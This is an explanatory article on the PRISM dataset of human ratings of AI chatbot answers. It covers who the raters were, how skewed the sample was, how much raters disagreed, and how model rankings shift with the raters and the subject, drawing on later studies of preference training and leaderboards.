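# What the PRISM dataset found about differences in human preferences and whose feedback counts

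## Who took part in PRISM and what they did

PRISM is a public dataset of people's opinions about AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Hannah Rose Kirk of the University of Oxford and eleven co-authors collected it in late 2023 and published it in 2024. In a survey, 1,500 people described themselves and what they want from such systems. Most of them then talked with models drawn from a set of 21 and rated the answers. The dataset links each rating to the profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can examine whether different people prefer different models and how far a result depends on who did the rating.

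### Human feedback and the people who give it

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast body of web text. They then train it to follow instructions, and after that they usually train it on human feedback, which consists of people's ratings of its answers or choices between them. In the basic method, as Chalkidis (2025) describes it in *Decoding Alignment*, an early version of the model produces alternative answers to one prompt, a rater marks the better one, and the developers adjust the model towards the preferred kind of answer and away from the rejected kind. Often they first train a separate "reward model" to predict the raters' judgements, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers use preference data because nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer, as *Reinforcement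 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Ratings are also used to compare finished models, for example on public leaderboards that rank them by users' votes.

Who rates an AI model's answer hardly matters if the question is what the capital of France is, but it may matter a good deal if the question is whether abortion is wrong. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) draws this contrast and compares its sample with the raters in five early, widely known studies. In a 2022 study by the AI company Anthropic, 28 people, all living in the United States, supplied more than 80% of the feedback. OpenAI's 2022 study of training models to follow instructions had 40 raters, of whom 19 gave details about themselves. Such details exist for 21 people in a 2020 OpenAI study on summarising text. The remaining two studies had 324 and 533 participants, but one recruited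 only in the United States and the other only in the United Kingdom. *How we can better align Large Language Models with diverse humans* (Kirk and Hale, 2024) reports a similar finding from a review of 95 papers, where feedback typically came from small groups that did not necessarily represent any larger population.

Outsiders now have little means of checking whether this has changed. Chalkidis reviewed the public documentation of six model families from five companies and found little on how the companies select and train their raters, or on how the raters' backgrounds might affect the data. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the major developers virtually stopped reporting on raters' backgrounds after 2022. Developers also increasingly replace human ratings with ratings by other AI models. The question of whose judgement counts remains, because, as *Reflections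 and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this moves the decision to the judging model and to whoever writes its instructions.

PRISM's main contribution is linking ratings to the people who gave them. Such fine demographic detail remains rare in public preference data, according to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026). It also helped the paper win the only best paper award in the 2024 Datasets and Benchmarks track at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The track had accepted 460 of 1,820 submissions, and the organisers named the winners on 10 December (AIhub, 2024). The award citation, which Cuturi, Belgrave and colleagues (2024) published in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Awards*, mentions the participants from 75 countries, the subjective and multicultural material and the comparison of more than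 20 models. It credits the paper with "high societal value" and with making research on pluralism and disagreement in human feedback possible. These reasons concern the dataset's value as a resource, so the award does not certify each finding in the paper.

### The survey and the conversations

Kirk and colleagues recruited adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They collected data from 22 November to 22 December 2023. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average.

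Participants began with the survey, which asked how familiar they were with language models (10% were not familiar at all, while 84% had knowingly used one, directly or inside another product). They wrote a few sentences telling an imagined AI system how to behave, and a few more about their own values. They used sliders to show how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy, safety and creativity. They then answered the usual demographic questions, describing their ethnicity and religion in their own words, and the researchers later sorted these descriptions into broader groups.

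In the second stage, each participant was supposed to have six conversations, two of each of three types. Participants chose the type before writing anything, and each type came with only a loose instruction.

| Conversation type | What to talk about | Conversations collected |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | Anything at all | 3,113 (38.9%) |
| Values guided | Something important to the participant or representing their values, such as work, religion, family, politics or culture | 2,460 (30.7%) |
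| Controversy guided | Something controversial, or on which people in the participant's community, culture or country would disagree | 2,438 (30.4%) |

The participant then wrote a prompt in their own words to start the first exchange, called the opening turn. The software sent the prompt to four of the 21 models, drawn at random, and showed their answers side by side without the models' names. If a model failed or took longer than 30 seconds, the participant saw fewer than four answers. The participant rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number, so that earlier scores would not influence later ones.

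Most feedback datasets record only which of two answers a rater preferred. A slider also captures how strong the preference is, so it distinguishes a rater who finds one answer slightly better than another from a rater who finds the second one dreadful. Researchers can turn scores into rankings afterwards, but not the reverse. However, scores are noisier and harder to compare between people, since one person's 70 may be another's 50. The recorded scores bunch at 1, at 100 and at 50, where the slider started. Kirk and colleagues concede that it might have been wiser to make participants rank the answers, or to collect both ratings and rankings.

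The rest of the conversation used the model with the highest score, with ties broken at random. Participants had to write at least one more message, and the researchers encouraged them to vary the length between two and ten turns; the average was 3.4. At each later turn, participants rated two answers from the chosen model, which differed only because the model generates text with some randomness. Only the opening turn therefore compares different models on the same prompt. Kirk and colleagues cannot rule out that some participants chose to continue with a "bad" model because an offensive or provocative one was more fun to talk to. At the end of each conversation, participants rated the chosen model on specific qualities, said which of these had influenced their choice, and wrote a short comment.

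Of the 1,500 people who completed the survey, 1,396 went on to hold 8,011 conversations and score 68,371 answers. The average participant held 5.7 conversations rather than six, because some lost count, misunderstood the instructions or had technical trouble. Two cyberattacks on the website, on 28 November and 1 December, interrupted many sessions. To keep an uneven mix of conversation types from distorting comparisons, the researchers also marked out a balanced subset of 6,669 conversations. It covers the 1,246 participants for whom they could select equal numbers of all three types.

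### The models

Kirk and colleagues chose the 21 models in October 2023. Twelve were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and the German company Aleph Alpha, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. The other nine were open models that anyone could download, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B. All 21 are long out of date, so PRISM is no guide to which model to use today. The average participant rated about 14 of the 21, and each model appeared in about 1,430 conversations.

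People tend to favour longer answers, so the researchers instructed every model to keep to around 50 words. Most models did not, and answers averaged 89 words, with some breaking off mid-sentence when they hit a hard limit. The comparison was also uneven because some models had been trained to follow single instructions but not to hold a conversation. And because developers had already trained the models to behave in certain ways, participants could choose only among the behaviours on offer. If a group wanted something that no 2023 model provided, the scores could not show it.

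### The sample and its skews

The researchers wanted depth in a few countries and breadth across the world. For depth, they used Prolific's census-representative samples, which are meant to match the census in age, gender and ethnicity and were available only for the United States and the United Kingdom. They planned to recruit 300 people in each country but ended up with 386 in the United States and 341 in the United Kingdom, because the cyberattacks led some participants to return after others had taken their places. The American sample had too many White and middle-aged people, and the British one had too few people over 65. Dropping some participants brought both samples closer to the census but reduced them to 230 Americans and 243 Britons. Neither sample was balanced for income, education or politics.

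To broaden the sample, the researchers opened separate recruitment studies for other countries and capped the places in each so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate. The pool of eligible workers still limited the sample's breadth. Participants had to be fluent in English and, according to their Prolific records, live in the country where they were born. About 100,600 workers met both conditions. About 70% of them were in the United States or the United Kingdom, and all those in Africa were in South Africa.

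PRISM's participants are more varied than those in most earlier feedback datasets, but they are far from representative of the world's population. They were born in 75 countries, but 42% were born in the United States or the United Kingdom. In the sample, 64.6% were White, nearly 59% had a university degree, and about half were under 35. Of the 1,500 participants, 31 were Muslim and five were Hindu. About 99% of the text is in English. All participants were internet users who had chosen to do paid online tasks, and Kirk and colleagues warn that their incentives may differ from those of the wider public.

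The regional groups need particular care, because several of the paper's findings compare regions. The paper usually assigns people to a region by birth:

- **Asia** has 60 participants, with no more than nine from any one country. Only 18 people in the whole dataset lived in Asia outside the Middle East, all of them in Japan or South Korea, so more than 40 of the 60 had moved elsewhere.
- **Africa** has 118 participants, of whom 91 were born in South Africa and 19 in Nigeria.
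- **The Middle East** has 50 participants, and 47 of them (94%) were born in Israel.

A PRISM result for "Africa" thus mostly describes English-speaking South Africans who work online, and a result for "the Middle East" almost entirely describes people from Israel. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a newer dataset built to capture differences in values between countries, criticises PRISM for leaning strongly towards the West and lacking diversity in values.

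### What the researchers decided in advance

Kirk and colleagues steered participants towards conversations about values and controversial topics, where they expected the most disagreement, and 61% of the conversations are of those two types. They also gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, because they wanted each person's own opinion. These choices suit a study of how people differ, but they mean that the amount of disagreement in PRISM does not show how much people disagree about a model's answers to everyday requests, such as fixing a spreadsheet or drafting an email. The unguided conversations are closer to ordinary use, though even there the participants were paid volunteers who had to think of something to say.

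Later studies have reused parts of PRISM's design. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a larger dataset, with 3,603 raters in five countries, whose instructions reuse PRISM's wording about values. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the original participants two years later and gave them the same three conversation types, plus a new one on emotional wellbeing.

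The 2024 paper uses the data in three case studies, which cover whether different people raise different topics, whether they prefer different models, and how everyone else is affected when a model is chosen using only some people's ratings.

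## Which groups raised which topics, and where raters disagreed

The first case study is about whether different people raise different topics, which affects how to interpret their ratings. If women mostly asked about one subject and men about another, a gap between their scores might come from the subject rather than a difference in preferences.

### Sorting the prompts into topics

Kirk and colleagues looked for topics only in the 8,011 opening prompts, which participants wrote before any model had replied. A program turned each prompt into a list of 768 numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings had similar lists. A second program compressed each list to 20 numbers, and a third found 22 dense groups of at least 80 prompts each, leaving about 30% of the prompts ungrouped. GPT-4 Turbo then proposed a name for each group from its typical words and prompts, and the researchers checked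 the names.

The resulting topics include job search (448 prompts), religion (441), elections (401), recipes (360), climate change (193), abortion (158) and the weather (85). The grouping is rough, and the weather topic includes a question about when Blackpool's Christmas lights go on. Opening prompts also leave out a good deal about the people who wrote them. People more often asked for the model's view on abortion than gave their own, so two people with opposite views can easily end up in the same topic.

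### Who raised what

Kirk and colleagues first calculated an "over-representation factor", which is a group's share of the prompts on a topic divided by its share of the whole sample. A factor of 1 means that the group raised the topic as often as its size would predict. Women made up 48% of the sample and wrote 168 of the 286 prompts on gender and LGBTQ+ issues (58.7%), so their factor is about 1.2. The absolute difference is small. If women also wrote about 48% of all prompts, then 4.4% of their prompts were on this topic, compared with 3.6% of everyone's. Non-binary participants have a factor above 2, but it is based on only 14 prompts.

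Because characteristics overlap, the factor cannot show which one lies behind a difference. People from one region, for example, may also tend to share a religion. Kirk and colleagues therefore ran a regression for each of the 22 topics to estimate the contribution of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Each regression predicted whether a prompt belonged to the topic from the participant's gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion, plus the conversation type. Each estimate, or coefficient, gives the change in the probability of raising the topic relative to a reference group. The reference groups were men, 18- to 24-year-olds, people born in the United States, White people, people with no religion, and unguided conversations. The researchers did not treat prompts from the same person as independent.

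Women and non-binary participants were more likely than men to raise gender and LGBTQ+ issues. Participants aged 55 and over were more likely than the youngest group to ask about elections and travel, and less likely to ask about relationships or finding a job. Black participants raised climate change less often than White participants. People born in the United States asked about abortion more often than people from almost every other region.

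Participants from the Middle East were much more likely to raise the Israel–Palestine conflict, which is unsurprising because the study began less than seven weeks after the attack of 7 October 2023. The regression cannot separate the effects of nationality, religion and ethnicity here because they overlap so heavily. Nearly all of this group came from Israel, 57% were Jewish, and 40% described their ethnicity in ways that the researchers classified as "Other".

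The 22 regressions produced 638 coefficients for identity, of which 73 (11%) were significant at the 99% level. Chance alone would produce about six, so the groups did differ in what they raised. But conversation type had a far more consistent effect. Kirk and colleagues report 110 significant coefficients out of 682, which leaves 37 out of 44 for conversation type. When asked to discuss something controversial, participants wrote more prompts about gender, abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict. When asked to discuss values, they wrote more about relationships, work and religion. Unguided conversations were more often about popular culture, recipes and travel. Climate change was the only topic with no significant link to conversation type.

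The gap between 11% and 84% somewhat exaggerates how much more conversation type matters than identity. Each conversation type covers thousands of prompts, while some identity groups have only a few dozen members, and a real effect is harder to detect in a small group. Still, it makes sense that an instruction to discuss something controversial would shape a prompt more than the writer's age or religion does.

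People's identities and the instructions they received explain little of what any one person chose to write about. Together, all the variables accounted for an average of 3% of the variation in whether a prompt belonged to a given topic, ranging from 0.8% for AI to 11% for managing relationships. Knowing someone's demographic profile would therefore be of little help in guessing their next prompt. These low figures don't show that group differences are trivial, because such figures are normal when the outcome is a rare yes-or-no event.

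Inferring a participant's demographics from their conversations is also hard. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, gave PRISM conversations to Kimi K2.6, a large and recent language model, and asked it to infer seven facts about each participant. It did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of them, gender (58.6 against 49.8 on a 100-point accuracy measure) and whether the participant was a native English speaker (70.4 against 58.9). It did slightly or much worse on age, education, marital status, ethnicity and religion, and it never guessed that a participant was 55 or older. The researchers had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning to save computing costs, so it might do better with reasoning on.

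Small differences in the topics groups raise can still affect the answers they get. Neplenbroek and colleagues added a question about what salary to ask for to the end of each PRISM conversation and compared the answers of three other models. The recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. Across PRISM and a second dataset, the gap between the most distant demographic groups averaged $342 where it was significant. Conversations about looking for work drew lower recommendations. Younger people have more of those conversations, which helps explain why they received slightly lower recommendations on average, even though the models were poor at inferring age.

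### Prompts that different people shared

People from different backgrounds also asked many of the same questions. To find these, Kirk and colleagues grouped the opening prompts again, this time only with others that had nearly the same meaning, such as different phrasings of a question about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. After they removed groups whose prompts all came from one person, 273 groups remained.

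For each cluster, the researchers measured how varied the participants who wrote its prompts were in gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region. They used entropy, which is zero when everyone belongs to the same group and rises as people spread more evenly over more groups. They then compared each cluster with random sets of participants of the same size. In 84% of cases, the participants in the cluster were at least as mixed as chance would predict. This test would detect only strong sorting by background, because the average cluster holds fewer than four prompts, and three or four people drawn at random may be very alike or very different.

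Some topics came mainly from one group, and most of these concerned national politics. The largest demographically uniform clusters were about American gun laws, raised mainly by White participants in the United States, and about Scottish independence, Brexit and British elections, raised by White participants in the United Kingdom. Smaller ones covered indigenous treaties in Australia and New Zealand and the politics of Mexico, Argentina and Chile. But many of the biggest clusters, including those on abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict, drew people from several countries. An even stricter definition of similarity grouped 14 people who had asked "Does God exist?" in almost exactly those words. Half of them were religious, and they came from every region in the dataset.

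The paper understates this shared ground by a factor of nearly four. It reports that 3.4% of prompts fall in such clusters, but that figure is the number of clusters (273) divided by the number of prompts (8,011). The clusters average 3.77 prompts each, so they hold about 1,030 prompts, or 13% of the total, which still leaves most prompts without a close match.

### Different scores for the same answer

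Kirk and colleagues found 40 cases in which at least two participants had rated the same answer to the same prompt, so their scores can be compared directly. Within each case, the highest and lowest scores were 35.4 points apart on average.

| Opening prompt | Answer | Raters | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does God exist? | "yes" | 3 | 71, 17, 17 |
| Hello | A greeting that mentions a 50-word limit | 3 | 100, 24, 1 |
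| Hello | A plain greeting and offer of help | 8 | From 21 to 100 |
| What is your name | The model's name and its developer | 2 | 98, 85 |
| Good morning | A plain greeting and offer of help | 2 | 94, 93 |

A score does not show why a participant gave it. The scores for "yes" could reflect religious belief or, equally, irritation at a one-word reply to a large question. In the "Hello" reply that drew scores from 1 to 100, the model repeated part of the researchers' hidden instruction about length, which some participants may have found helpful and others strange.

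Kirk and colleagues also found 44 cases in which one person had rated the same answer more than once. Those ratings differed by an average of 5.8 points, with a median of 1. Compared with the 35.4-point difference between raters, this suggests that each person rates fairly consistently but that people differ a good deal from one another.

However, the 5.8 figure overstates how consistent participants were. Most repeats arose when two related models, such as Claude 2 and Claude 2.1, gave identical replies to one prompt. The participant saw both replies on the same screen and only had to put two sliders in about the same place.

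Raters look less consistent when the repeats are further apart. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM for cases in which one participant had rated nearly the same answer to nearly the same prompt more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, or about one in five, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, with scores of 10, 50 and 100.

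Of the 136 pairs, 44 involved exactly the same prompt, answer and model, and Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these by probable cause. They classed 25 (57%) as "non-attitudes", a survey research term for answers given without any real opinion. Greetings were typical, since they offer little to like or dislike. They classed another 14 (32%) as preferences formed on the spot. One participant, for example, scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. The researchers relied on their own reading of each text to assign categories, and they selected these 44 cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the percentages do not describe ratings in general.

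Part of the 35.4-point gap between people must therefore come from the same inconsistency that appears in a single person's ratings. Another part comes from differences in how people use the slider. The gap also tends to widen as more people rate an answer, although 26 of the 40 contexts had only two raters. People probably do disagree, but 40 cases, most of them trivial exchanges, are too few to show how much.

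### Is there more disagreement about values and controversy?

The opening survey fits Kirk and colleagues' expectation that people would disagree most about values and controversial subjects. Participants rated how important various qualities were in a language model. They gave factuality, fluency and helpfulness average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16, so most people put all three near the top. They gave an average score of 54 to whether a model should reflect their own values, with a standard deviation of 26. Those answers were concentrated around the middle and thinned out towards both ends, so participants held a wide range of views rather than forming two opposing camps.

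Of the 332 participants who used a free-text box for other qualities, some wanted a model to sound more human, while others wanted it to be honest about being a machine.

But these are opinions about AI systems in general. People can agree that accuracy is vital and still disagree about whether "yes" is an accurate answer to "Does God exist?" The survey answers were also only weakly related to the reasons the same people later gave for choosing one model over another.

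Better evidence would come from having the same people rate the same set of answers from unguided, values-guided and controversy-guided conversations, then comparing the spread of scores for each type. PRISM does not allow this, because participants wrote their own prompts and rated only the replies to them. The 40 fixed contexts don't solve the problem, since many are greetings or introductions and only three are about religion. Model rankings do change with the conversation type, but this shows only that the subject affects which model wins, which could happen even if people disagreed equally about every subject.

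Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, came closer by having new people rate existing PRISM answers. To compare written answers with spoken ones, they took 100 exchanges from unguided conversations and removed anything offensive or distressing. Each exchange had two alternative answers. In the written condition, 48 people in the United States each rated 20 exchanges on PRISM's scale, which gave about nine ratings per answer.

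Even on this harmless material, individual raters agreed poorly. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree exactly on each answer's score and 0 when scores are unrelated to the answer being rated. It was 0.24 for a single rater, meaning that only about a quarter of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers. The rest came from the raters and from noise. Averaging nine people's scores raised the figure to 0.74, just short of the 0.75 that researchers conventionally call good.

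The new raters' average score was within half a point of the original participants', so they were not unusually harsh or generous. A low correlation can also arise when the answers are about equally good, because there are then few differences in quality for raters to agree on. Even so, one person's rating of an everyday, uncontroversial answer was a poor guide to another person's. Broukhim and colleagues did not re-rate any values guided or controversy guided conversations, so they cannot say whether agreement on those would have been even lower.

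A training experiment offers more indirect evidence. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method for training a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It assumes that the probability of a person preferring one answer depends on the difference in quality between the two, multiplied by a number called beta. A large beta makes the choice almost certain even when the difference is small, while a beta close to zero makes it nearly random. Standard DPO uses the same beta for every comparison, as if all preferences were equally strong.

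*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed number with a range of values and learns their average and spread from the data. A wide spread suggests that some preferences in a dataset are strong and others weak. During training, the spread generally stayed wider on PRISM than on an older Anthropic dataset, which had about 115 raters and covered only helpfulness and harmlessness. To test the method on PRISM, the researchers trained a small model, Pythia-2.8B, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare its answers with those of a version that had not been trained on preferences. The trained model won 51.1% of comparisons with standard DPO and 59.6% or 62.3% with MixDPO, depending on the mathematical form of the spread.

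PRISM's value-laden prompts might explain the wider spread, but so might its larger and more varied group of raters, or the wider range of models they compared. Imai and colleagues measured how strongly the trained model favoured the answers people had preferred separately for each of the three conversation types. MixDPO did better than standard DPO on all three, including unguided conversations. However, they did not estimate a separate spread for each type, and beta describes how strongly people prefer one answer to another, not whether they prefer the same one.

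## How model rankings changed with the raters and the subject

In the second case study, Kirk and colleagues examined whether different groups prefer different models. People from different groups had rarely rated the same answer, so the researchers compared whole models instead, assuming that a model answers similar prompts in similar ways. They ranked the 21 models by each group's scores and measured how much each ranking differed from the ranking for everyone.

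The researchers used only opening turns from the balanced subset to limit the risk that differences between groups reflect what people talked about rather than what they prefer. The subset balances the three conversation types but not the topics within them.

### From scores to a ranking

The ranking method, rank centrality, starts by splitting each opening turn into battles between pairs of models. Four answers make six pairs, and the model with the higher score in each pair wins. If the scores are within 5 points, the battle is a tie and counts as one win for each model. A model's win rate against another is the share of their battles that it won.

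The next step is an imaginary random walk among the models, which can start at any of them. On each turn, one of the other models is drawn at random as a challenger, and the walk moves to it with a probability equal to the challenger's win rate against the current model. Otherwise, the walk stays where it is until the next turn. After many turns, the share of time spent at each model settles at a fixed value, wherever the walk began. The walk stays longer at models that usually beat their challengers, so a larger share means a higher rank.

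Here is an invented example with three models and two groups of raters:

| | A beats B | A beats C | B beats C | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | 70% | 60% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Group 2 | 40% | 50% | 70% | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

The shares are the values at which the walk arrives at each model as often as it leaves. In group 1, B and C challenge A equally often and win 40% and 30% of the time, so the walk leaves A on 35% of the steps it spends there. A's share is 0.48, so these departures make up about 17% of all steps. The walk moves to A on 30% of the steps it spends at B and 35% of those it spends at C, and these arrivals also make up about 17% of all steps.

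Model A comes first in group 1 and B in group 2. If the two groups counted equally in a single ranking, B would narrowly win, and nothing in that ranking would reveal that group 1 preferred A. (Kirk and colleagues also credited every model with a small number of wins at the start, which this example leaves out.)

The researchers chose this method because raw scores are hard to compare between people and Elo ratings depend on the order of the battles. They still tried both, along with average win rates and scores adjusted for each person's use of the slider. They measured agreement between the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order. It ranged from 0.8 to 1. At 0.8, two rankings of 21 models disagree about 21 of the 210 pairs.

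Models in the middle of the ranking changed places under these methods and when the researchers varied the margin for a tie, but the top and bottom stayed fairly stable. The researchers based their recommended margin of 5 to 10 points on the 44 repeated ratings. Those ratings overstate how consistent people are, so some battles counted as wins are probably noise.

### Chance, subject and region

Kirk and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people and ranked the models in each to see how much a ranking changes by chance. These samples barely separated the top ten models. Each pair of models met in an average of 168 battles in the full balanced subset, compared with 14 in a sample of 100 people. A model that truly wins 60% of its battles against another would fail to win most of 14 battles about 30% of the time. With samples of 10 people, who supply about one battle per pair of models,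 almost any model could rank near the top. Some influential feedback studies have relied on fewer than 100 raters.

The subject of the conversation also changed the ranking. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in controversy-guided conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. Differences between raters cannot explain the change, because the same people supplied all three types of conversation in equal numbers. Each type also still has about 56 battles per pair of models, so the comparison is fairly strong.

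The regional results are weaker. Compared with their overall ranks, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants born in the United States, Llama 2 7B fell seven among those born in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those born in Africa. But the Asian group has only 60 members, fewer than the samples of 100 that were too noisy to separate the leading models. At the dataset's average rate, the Asian group would supply about eight battles per pair of models, the African group about 16, and the American group about 46. These are overestimates, because some members of each group are not in the balanced subset.

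The researchers also picked out each model's largest rise and largest fall across the groups. With 21 models and nine regions of more than one person, there are 189 possible shifts, and the most extreme would look impressive even if region made no difference. A fair test would draw random groups of 60 people and count how often some model moved seven places. Kirk and colleagues report no such test. Llama 2 7B's fall in Asia and Mistral 7B's rise in Africa could easily be due to chance. The American result is based on more data, but the shift is smaller.

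### Why GPT models did worse than on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a free public website for comparing language models. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The votes feed a widely cited leaderboard.

Kirk and colleagues compared the 14 models that appeared in both PRISM and the Arena's published data. Some pairs of models had been compared far more often than others, so the researchers drew 80 battles per pair from each dataset, calculated rank centrality, and repeated this 1,000 times. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on the Arena, and open models such as Zephyr 7B did better. The margins of error are probably somewhat too narrow, because the method treats battles as independent even though up to six come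 from one person's scores on one screen.

The researchers suggest three reasons why the rankings differ: Arena users bring more coding and other practical tasks, PRISM's raters are more varied, and paid participants may have different motives from volunteers. PRISM also differs in instructing models to keep answers to about 50 words. Because all of these factors changed at once, the comparison cannot separate their effects. The first reason has some independent support, since Zephyr 7B also did better on controversial subjects within PRISM, where the raters were the same.

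The style of the answers may also affect people's scores. After reading head-to-head comparisons between GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Cohere's Command model, the researchers listed features that might have influenced the scores. They then ran a regression on 30,049 answers from opening turns to estimate the effect of each feature with the others held constant.

| Feature of the answer | Estimated change in score |
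|---|---|
| Each additional 100 characters | +2.7 |
| A numbered or bulleted list | +7.2 |
| A question mark at the very end | +2.6 |
| At least one line break | −10.8 |
| A stock phrase of refusal | −9.0 |
| The name of the model or its developer | −3.6 |
| A reminder such as "As an AI language model" | −2.3 |

A list always contains line breaks, so on these estimates it lowers the score by 3.6 points overall if the answer stays the same length. The regression also did not control for the model, the rater or the prompt, so other factors may explain some of these effects. Line breaks may be more common in answers from models that people disliked for other reasons, and refusals may be most common on prompts where people give every answer a low score.

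Together, the measured features of style explain only 6% of the variation in scores. Individual scores are so noisy that a much higher figure was unlikely.

The paper also reports that at least one model refused in 9% of conversations, and that in those cases participants chose a model that had not refused 73% of the time. We can't tell whether 73% is above or below chance without knowing how many models refused each time. If one of four answers is a refusal, someone choosing at random will avoid it 75% of the time, but with two refusals the figure falls to 50%. The nine-point penalty in the regression is better evidence that participants disliked refusals, despite its limits.

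Later work with far more votes also finds that presentation matters. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Chatbot Arena. It estimated how answers' formatting, length and language related to winning, adjusting for each model's overall strength. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, which would turn an even chance into about 53%. Answers with more varied vocabulary had 17% higher odds.

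These effects are small in a single battle, but they add up over a ranking. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for all the features, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. Adjusting for formatting alone moved one Mistral model from 3rd to 24th. However, the adjusted ranking did not clearly match independent tests of ability any better. A longer or better organised answer may be more useful, so adjusting for style can also remove some differences in quality.

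### Were the models too alike to reveal differences in values?

Participants could choose only among the answers they were given, so their rankings can show a difference in values only if the models' answers reflect different values. For example, if one group wants religious comfort after a bereavement and another wants secular advice, their rankings may still agree when all four answers are secular.

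*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives evidence that this is a real problem. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday prompts, and the researchers had selected the answers to express different values. Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress personal autonomy.

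People in every country varied widely between traditional and secular values, and between survival and self-expression values, but 21 leading models of the time did not. When answering in English, the models almost always leaned towards secular and self-expression values, a position only 41% of the human participants shared. When a model produced four answers to the same prompt, often none leaned towards traditional or survival values.

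The researchers then tested whether a model could learn these values from PRISM. They kept PRISM's opening prompts and prepared three sets of answers:

- the original answers from PRISM's 21 models;
- new answers from a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, which generated each one independently;
- new answers from the same Llama model, which this time had to write four answers at once that represented "diverse values".

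The researchers had a judge based on GPT-4o pick whichever answer better expressed a given value, such as traditional values. They used these choices, not the participants' scores, to steer two Llama models towards that value by four methods, including DPO. The same judge then compared each steered model's answers with those of the original version.

Models trained further on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models answering separately, beat their earlier versions only about half the time, no better than chance. Training on the independent Llama answers didn't improve on this. Models trained on the deliberately varied answers, which all came from one model, won about 70% to 90% of the time.

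On 120 PRISM comparisons that people had labelled, the judge was right 86% of the time on the first dimension and 78% on the second. But the researchers used the same judge for all three sets, so its errors are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The experiment covers only two broad dimensions, and PRISM's answers may differ in other ways that matter to people, including whether a model takes a position.

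Differences between the regional rankings may well be due to style, refusals or chance rather than values. Similar rankings are also poor evidence that people in different regions want the same values from a model.

### Later leaderboards and how easily they change

A few votes can decide first place even on a leaderboard with a very large number of them. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched several leaderboards for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two replaced one version of GPT-4 with another in first place. In both of those votes, the version that moved into first had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

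This is a worst case, since the researchers looked for the most influential votes, and removing two at random would almost certainly change nothing. The two versions of GPT-4 also had nearly equal ratings, so the result shows that first place can mean very little when the leaders are close, but it is little evidence about large gaps between models. The ranking was much more robust on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions with expert raters, where Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the winner.

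The closest successor to PRISM's group comparison is HUMAINE, a leaderboard from Prolific, the company that supplied PRISM's participants. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports results from 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, who compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic, talked to two unnamed models at once for at least three turns, then picked a winner or declared a tie.

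The HUMAINE researchers recruited participants by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and obtained at least 1,848 comparisons for each of 22 groups. A sample of 100 PRISM participants gives more comparisons, about 2,800, but from only about 540 prompts. The HUMAINE analysis also estimates the effects of age, ethnicity and politics together, and pulls each group's results towards the overall average unless the data strongly suggest a difference. This makes large chance shifts less likely than in PRISM's separate regional rankings.

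Rankings varied most with the rater's age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Among Americans, Mistral's Magistral Medium came first with those aged 18 to 34 but fifth with those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it came second with the younger group and tenth with the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was first overall and did better with older people.

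Some of this may reflect the topics participants chose. Many of the lower-ranked models were also too close to separate, so small differences could move them several places. Even so, Petrova and colleagues offer much firmer evidence than PRISM that a ranking can depend on who the raters are, at least for age in two countries.

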